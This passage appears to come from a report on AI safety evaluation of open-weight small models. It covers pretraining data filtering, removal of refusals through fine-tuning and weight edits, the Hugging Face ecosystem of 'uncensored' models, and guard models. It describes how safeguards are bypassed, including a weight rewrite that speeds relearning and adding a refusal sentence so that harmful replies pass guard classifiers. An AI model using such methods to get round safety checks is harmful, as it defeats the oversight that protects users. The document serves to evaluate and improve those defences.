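Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models. Their largest model trained without medical words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For a filter that removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect of size in protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting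 viral proteins but no worse at predicting others.

The advantage in retraining was smaller in Rathi and Radford's models. To catch up, the model pretrained without medical words needed 13 times as much medical text as one whose medical knowledge they suppressed after pretraining. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, increased the text needed by a factor of only 1.5.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the same kind of recovery in a 1B model. After ordinary filtering, training on about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, brought the model level with an unfiltered one. They then changed pretraining so that every 50 steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. Recovery then took 2.1 million tokens, with almost no loss on general text. The increase in tokens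 needed grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to about 20 times at 1B.

These numbers are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured exam answers. A model can get better at predicting papers by picking up their style and vocabulary before it learns many facts. The unfiltered 1B model was also easy to match.

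The most serious challenge comes from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). Models with different weights can give exactly the same answers yet learn at different speeds. An attacker can therefore change a model's weights, without teaching it anything, so that later training works faster. Rosati and colleagues did this to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and then trained them on part of the biology exam for 293 steps.

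| Model (Rosati and colleagues) | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After further training, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the questions used in that training but scored 6 points lower on new questions. With three runs per model, that gap could be chance. An unfiltered model could also be made to look as resistant as a filtered one without removing any knowledge.

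Rosati and colleagues argue convincingly that the absence of a fact from a model does not reliably show how fast the model can learn it, because the model may already have everything else it needs. A claim that a filtered model withstands a given amount of retraining therefore has to allow for an attacker who first makes the model easier to train. But they go too far in concluding that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were written. They compared a filtered model rewritten to learn faster with an unfiltered model left as it was, and rewriting might have made the unfiltered model learn faster too. Training on exam questions may also teach a model more about the exam than about biology.

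### What filtering costs and who uses it

Filtering adds little to the computing a developer already needs for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive filter added 0.83 per cent. Pretraining itself is expensive, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all of their runs together. A developer who discovers a dangerous gap in the filter after release would have to pay for pretraining again.

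An attacker needs much less computing than a developer. Each hostile retraining run took about 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two GPUs), while training one of the models took about 15,600. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could run thousands. They think the real obstacle is finding good text to train on, and note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and exams. That argument is reasonable for secret or scattered knowledge, but weaker for anything that a few published papers explain.

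Many developers already filter their pretraining text, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had published exactly what it removed or how well the filter worked. According to the LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too*, Google's report on Gemma 2 describes considerable safety filtering. The post's author guesses that this is why even the Gemma 2 base model sometimes refuses requests. Google also mentions filtering for Gemma 3, yet the 4B chat model scored 53.7 per cent on the harder biology questions, well above O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. Filtering for harmful language or personal data evidently doesn't remove dual-use science, so a developer who wants to remove it has to filter for it specifically.

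*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences, but advises developers not to rely on it alone. It adds that researchers still don't know which training texts produce which abilities. Even a perfect filter would protect only models trained on the filtered data, and Llama-3.1-8B already has more of the biology knowledge that filtering is meant to remove than any model in *Deep Ignorance*.

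## What refusal training can be relied on for in a released small model

People who want a small model without refusals can often download one that someone else has already edited. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that their refusals have been removed. Stokel-Walker reported this in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the AI news site Transformer on 11 November 2026.

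### What the number of edited models shows

The total number of edited models depends on whether compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers, are included. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026, lists 3,471 original edited models and 8,164 compressed copies. About 41 per cent of all the entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the entries and nobody checked its decisions against human judgements.

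After a programmer released a tool in late 2025 that automates the removal of refusals, the number of new models edited to remove them rose from about 89 a month to about 338. These counts are good evidence that removing refusals takes little skill.

The counts are weaker evidence of how many people use the models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 of them, with an average of 15,461 downloads but only seven "likes" each. A few popular models pull up the download average. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten must account for at least 14 per cent of the total. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), bots and automated software tests inflate downloads, particularly for small models, while a company may download a model once and then serve it to many people.

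A tag doesn't show how many refusals are left, either. 10a Labs cites an earlier study in which such models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, so they still did not comply with about a quarter.

The count also doesn't show what people do with the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models, and general chatbots were the most common type. It classed a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other three-quarters could serve harmless or harmful ends. A malicious program that has been published has not necessarily been used to hurt anyone, and all the programs together averaged only about seven stars each, GitHub's version of likes.

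### Why edited models stay online

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that tries to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a May 2026 record by the independent monitoring service ConductAtlas. The rule depends on what a model is for, and removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself make it a hacking tool. But ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes that Hugging Face also reserves the right to act on new AI risks outside its listed categories, so it could remove more of these models.

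In early October, Hugging Face took down an edited version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Another edited GLM-5.3 from the same uploader remained. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not others like it.

Removing a model from Hugging Face may not do much once other people have copied it. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, so action against those accounts would affect far more files than action against the people who edit the models. One of the three has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models are still in circulation. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering edited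 models to everyone is a different matter. Takedowns could make casual misuse less convenient, but they wouldn't remove files people have already downloaded.

### Users, companies and owners of the weights

Refusal training is most useful against users who can only type into an application. They can't edit the weights, and usually can't change the system prompt or write the start of the reply. The better small models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests from these users, at no extra cost to the company running the application, but they do not stop a persistent user, as the test of 59 small models showed.

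Protection also varies by subject. Mitra found that attacks on Gemma 4 31B succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time for misinformation but almost never in four other categories. An application for news readers and one for chemistry students could therefore get very different protection from the same model.

A company that fine-tunes a model may accidentally remove some of the developer's refusals, as happened when researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions. The developer's safety scores no longer apply to the company's version. Unlike an attacker, the company wants to keep the refusals. It can retest the model after each round of training, add examples of refusal to its training data, or go back to an earlier version.

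Refusal training offers very little protection against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals. Added defences block some removal methods, but none has withstood all of them. Filtering the pretraining text helps only with the subjects the developer filtered out. Hobbyists and criminals remove refusals, and 10a Labs also describes a commercial AI service that commissioned a 24B model edited to remove them and sells access to it.

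### What developers promise

Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemma 4 mainly covers the model as released. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model to follow policies on child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment, and reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category. Outside tests only partly support this. Mitra found Gemma 4 31B harder to attack than its predecessors, but Deniz and colleagues found that the small E2B and E4B models resisted jailbreaks about as well as Gemma 3 did.

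The same report says safe applications need a "system-level approach" and encourages developers to configure safeguards for their own products. That is sensible advice for a company building an application. But the safety evaluations it describes do not test how many refusals survive fine-tuning or deliberate removal, so they give no grounds for relying on refusals once someone has changed the model. Qwen's tables for Qwen3.5-4B provide even less evidence because they leave out refusal.

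### Guard models

An application can add safeguards such as a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the user's request, the chat model's reply or both for harmful content. The application can then block any message the classifier flags. Llama Guard and WildGuard, which several research teams used to judge replies, are guard models.

Many guards are also small models. Nvidia made *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* by further training the 4B Gemma 3 chat model. It labels requests and replies, and a developer can give it rules for a particular product. According to the *ShieldGemma model card*, Google's ShieldGemma 2 is also built on the 4B Gemma 3 model. It checks images, and Google recommends using it as an input filter.

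Guards help an application because its users can't switch them off. They also have their own weights, so a company that accidentally weakens its chat model's refusals doesn't weaken the guard. If a chat model gives harmful answers to 20 out of 100 harmful requests and a guard catches 70 per cent of those answers, six get through. A guard offers no protection against someone who runs the chat model themselves, because they can leave the guard out.

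Guards can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. In August 2026, Feng, Zang and colleagues reported in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that adding a sentence of refusal to a harmful reply often makes a guard classify it as harmless. They tested nine guards from six families. The table gives results for five of them, with the refusal sentence at the start of the reply. The last two columns give the share of all harmful replies that a guard caught in their original form but missed when at least one of three refusal sentences was added.

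| Guard (Feng and colleagues) | Harmful replies caught, unaltered | Newly missed, refusal added | Newly missed, other sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

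These guards missed between a quarter and a third of the harmful replies even without the added sentence. With it, WildGuard would catch only about 30 per cent, so 14 harmful answers would get through in the example application instead of six.

The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training data includes 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, and every refusal is labelled harmless. A guard can do well on such data by treating an apology as a sign of safety. The two Nemotron guards were trained on more varied safe replies, including explanations of harm and offers of other help, and refusal wording affected them little more than an unrelated sentence did. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, shared the weakness. In the three families with guards of two sizes, the smaller guard was more vulnerable by an average of 6 to 7.5 percentage points.

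Feng and colleagues also cut the average failure rate of seven guard models from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent by suppressing a small set of attention heads and neurons, with little effect on the models' ordinary accuracy.

Although the researchers inserted the refusal sentences themselves, chat models sometimes write such replies on their own. After Bosco and Srinivasan edited RWKV-6, it apologised and then gave harmful help. The finding casts some doubt on research that uses guards as judges. Adding a refusal sentence to a compliant harmful reply led WildGuard to reclassify it as a refusal in a third of trials. Young used WildGuard to count the refusals left in edited models, so some of those counts may be too high. Young's second judge, Qwen3Guard, made the same mistake less often, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the counts are right because both can make it.

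### How much harm a small model can do

Losing refusals matters less if a model can't do anything dangerous. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, tested this with the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's programming model. They gave each model safe Python code and asked it to introduce an SQL injection flaw, a common mistake that lets an attacker hide database commands in ordinary input. They wanted examples for training software that finds such flaws.

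The researchers used 20 long samples from web applications and 50 short ones, and ran each test three times before and after removing the models' refusals. Automatic tools scanned the replies for the flaw, and two of the researchers checked every reply that a tool flagged. After the edit, the models refused almost no requests.

| Model and code (Carleo and colleagues) | Refused before edit | Flaw added before edit | Flaw added after edit |
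|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, long | 0.0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B, short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B, long | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7B, short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B, long | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| 14B, short | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

The 3B model hardly ever refused, but it still failed more than half the time. It often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part. Removing its refusals therefore could not help. The 7B model already had the ability before the edit, when it succeeded on about 81 per cent of the long samples it didn't refuse.

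Carleo and colleagues conclude that willingness and ability are separate, and that ability grows smoothly with size. Their results support the separation well for this task, but not the smooth growth, since the 7B and 14B models did about equally well and three sizes are too few to show a trend. The flaw in the task is also a textbook mistake. On a harder task the 7B model might be the one that is willing but unable, so the result doesn't show that 7B models can do serious damage. It does show that a conclusion about a 3B model may be wrong for a 7B one.

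It may also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for the whole family, reports that E4B scores 58.6 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and 52.0 per cent on a programming test. Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model from the previous generation, scores 42.4 and 29.1 per cent. Some of the improvement probably comes from written reasoning, which the Gemma 3 model did not use. These tests do not measure harmful ability, but skill in science and programming is also useful for harmful purposes.

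The most alarming recent evidence comes from models far above 8B. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and, in a separate test, complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warned that frontier abilities are now available to anyone without guardrails. That may be true of GLM-5.3, but it shouldn't be assumed of a model that fits on a phone. The developer of the automated removal tool is less worried and told Transformer that the edit merely turns a model into "an answering machine", though how much that matters depends on what the model can answer.

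People can do much harm without an especially capable model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This shows that people misuse open models that lack frontier abilities at scale, although these generators are not chat models. A 4B chat model can already write threats or fraudulent messages in large numbers.

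For now, losing refusals in a 2B to 8B model probably matters most for ordinary harms like these. The argument that small models lack dangerous expertise is reasonable for many current models, but it depends on the task and weakens with each generation of models. A developer who relies on it has to be right before release, because withdrawing the model afterwards won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

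### What to test before claiming robustness

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Before the edit, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B never introduced the flaw and might have seemed incapable of it. A developer who wants to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability should therefore test for it after removing the refusals.

| Claim about a model | Tests that would support it |
|---|---|
| It refuses harmful requests from users | New jailbreaks developed against this release, requests in short and long contexts, results for each kind of harm, and harmless requests that sound dangerous |
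| It stays safe when customers fine-tune it | Refusal rates after training on several ordinary datasets, with repeated runs |
| Its refusals are hard to remove | Prefill, harmful fine-tuning and several kinds of weight edit suited to its design, with the most successful attack reported |
| It lacks a dangerous ability | Attempts at the task with refusals removed, with relevant documents supplied, and after training on the subject |

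*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that any worst-case assessment should include harmful fine-tuning, because people can alter a released model however they like. The developer has to run these tests on each release. Mitra recommends a full re-evaluation after architectural changes such as adding image input.

Tests need varied contexts because refusal can depend heavily on context. The unedited 7B coding model refused 73 per cent of requests with long samples and 5 per cent of those with short ones, although the instruction was the same. A developer who tested only the long samples would have greatly overestimated the protection. People should also check a sample of the automatic judge's verdicts by hand, including replies that apologise before they answer. The developer should publish the actual rates, because "minimal policy violations" is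 too vague to help a company compare two models or tell whether its own fine-tuning has made one worse.
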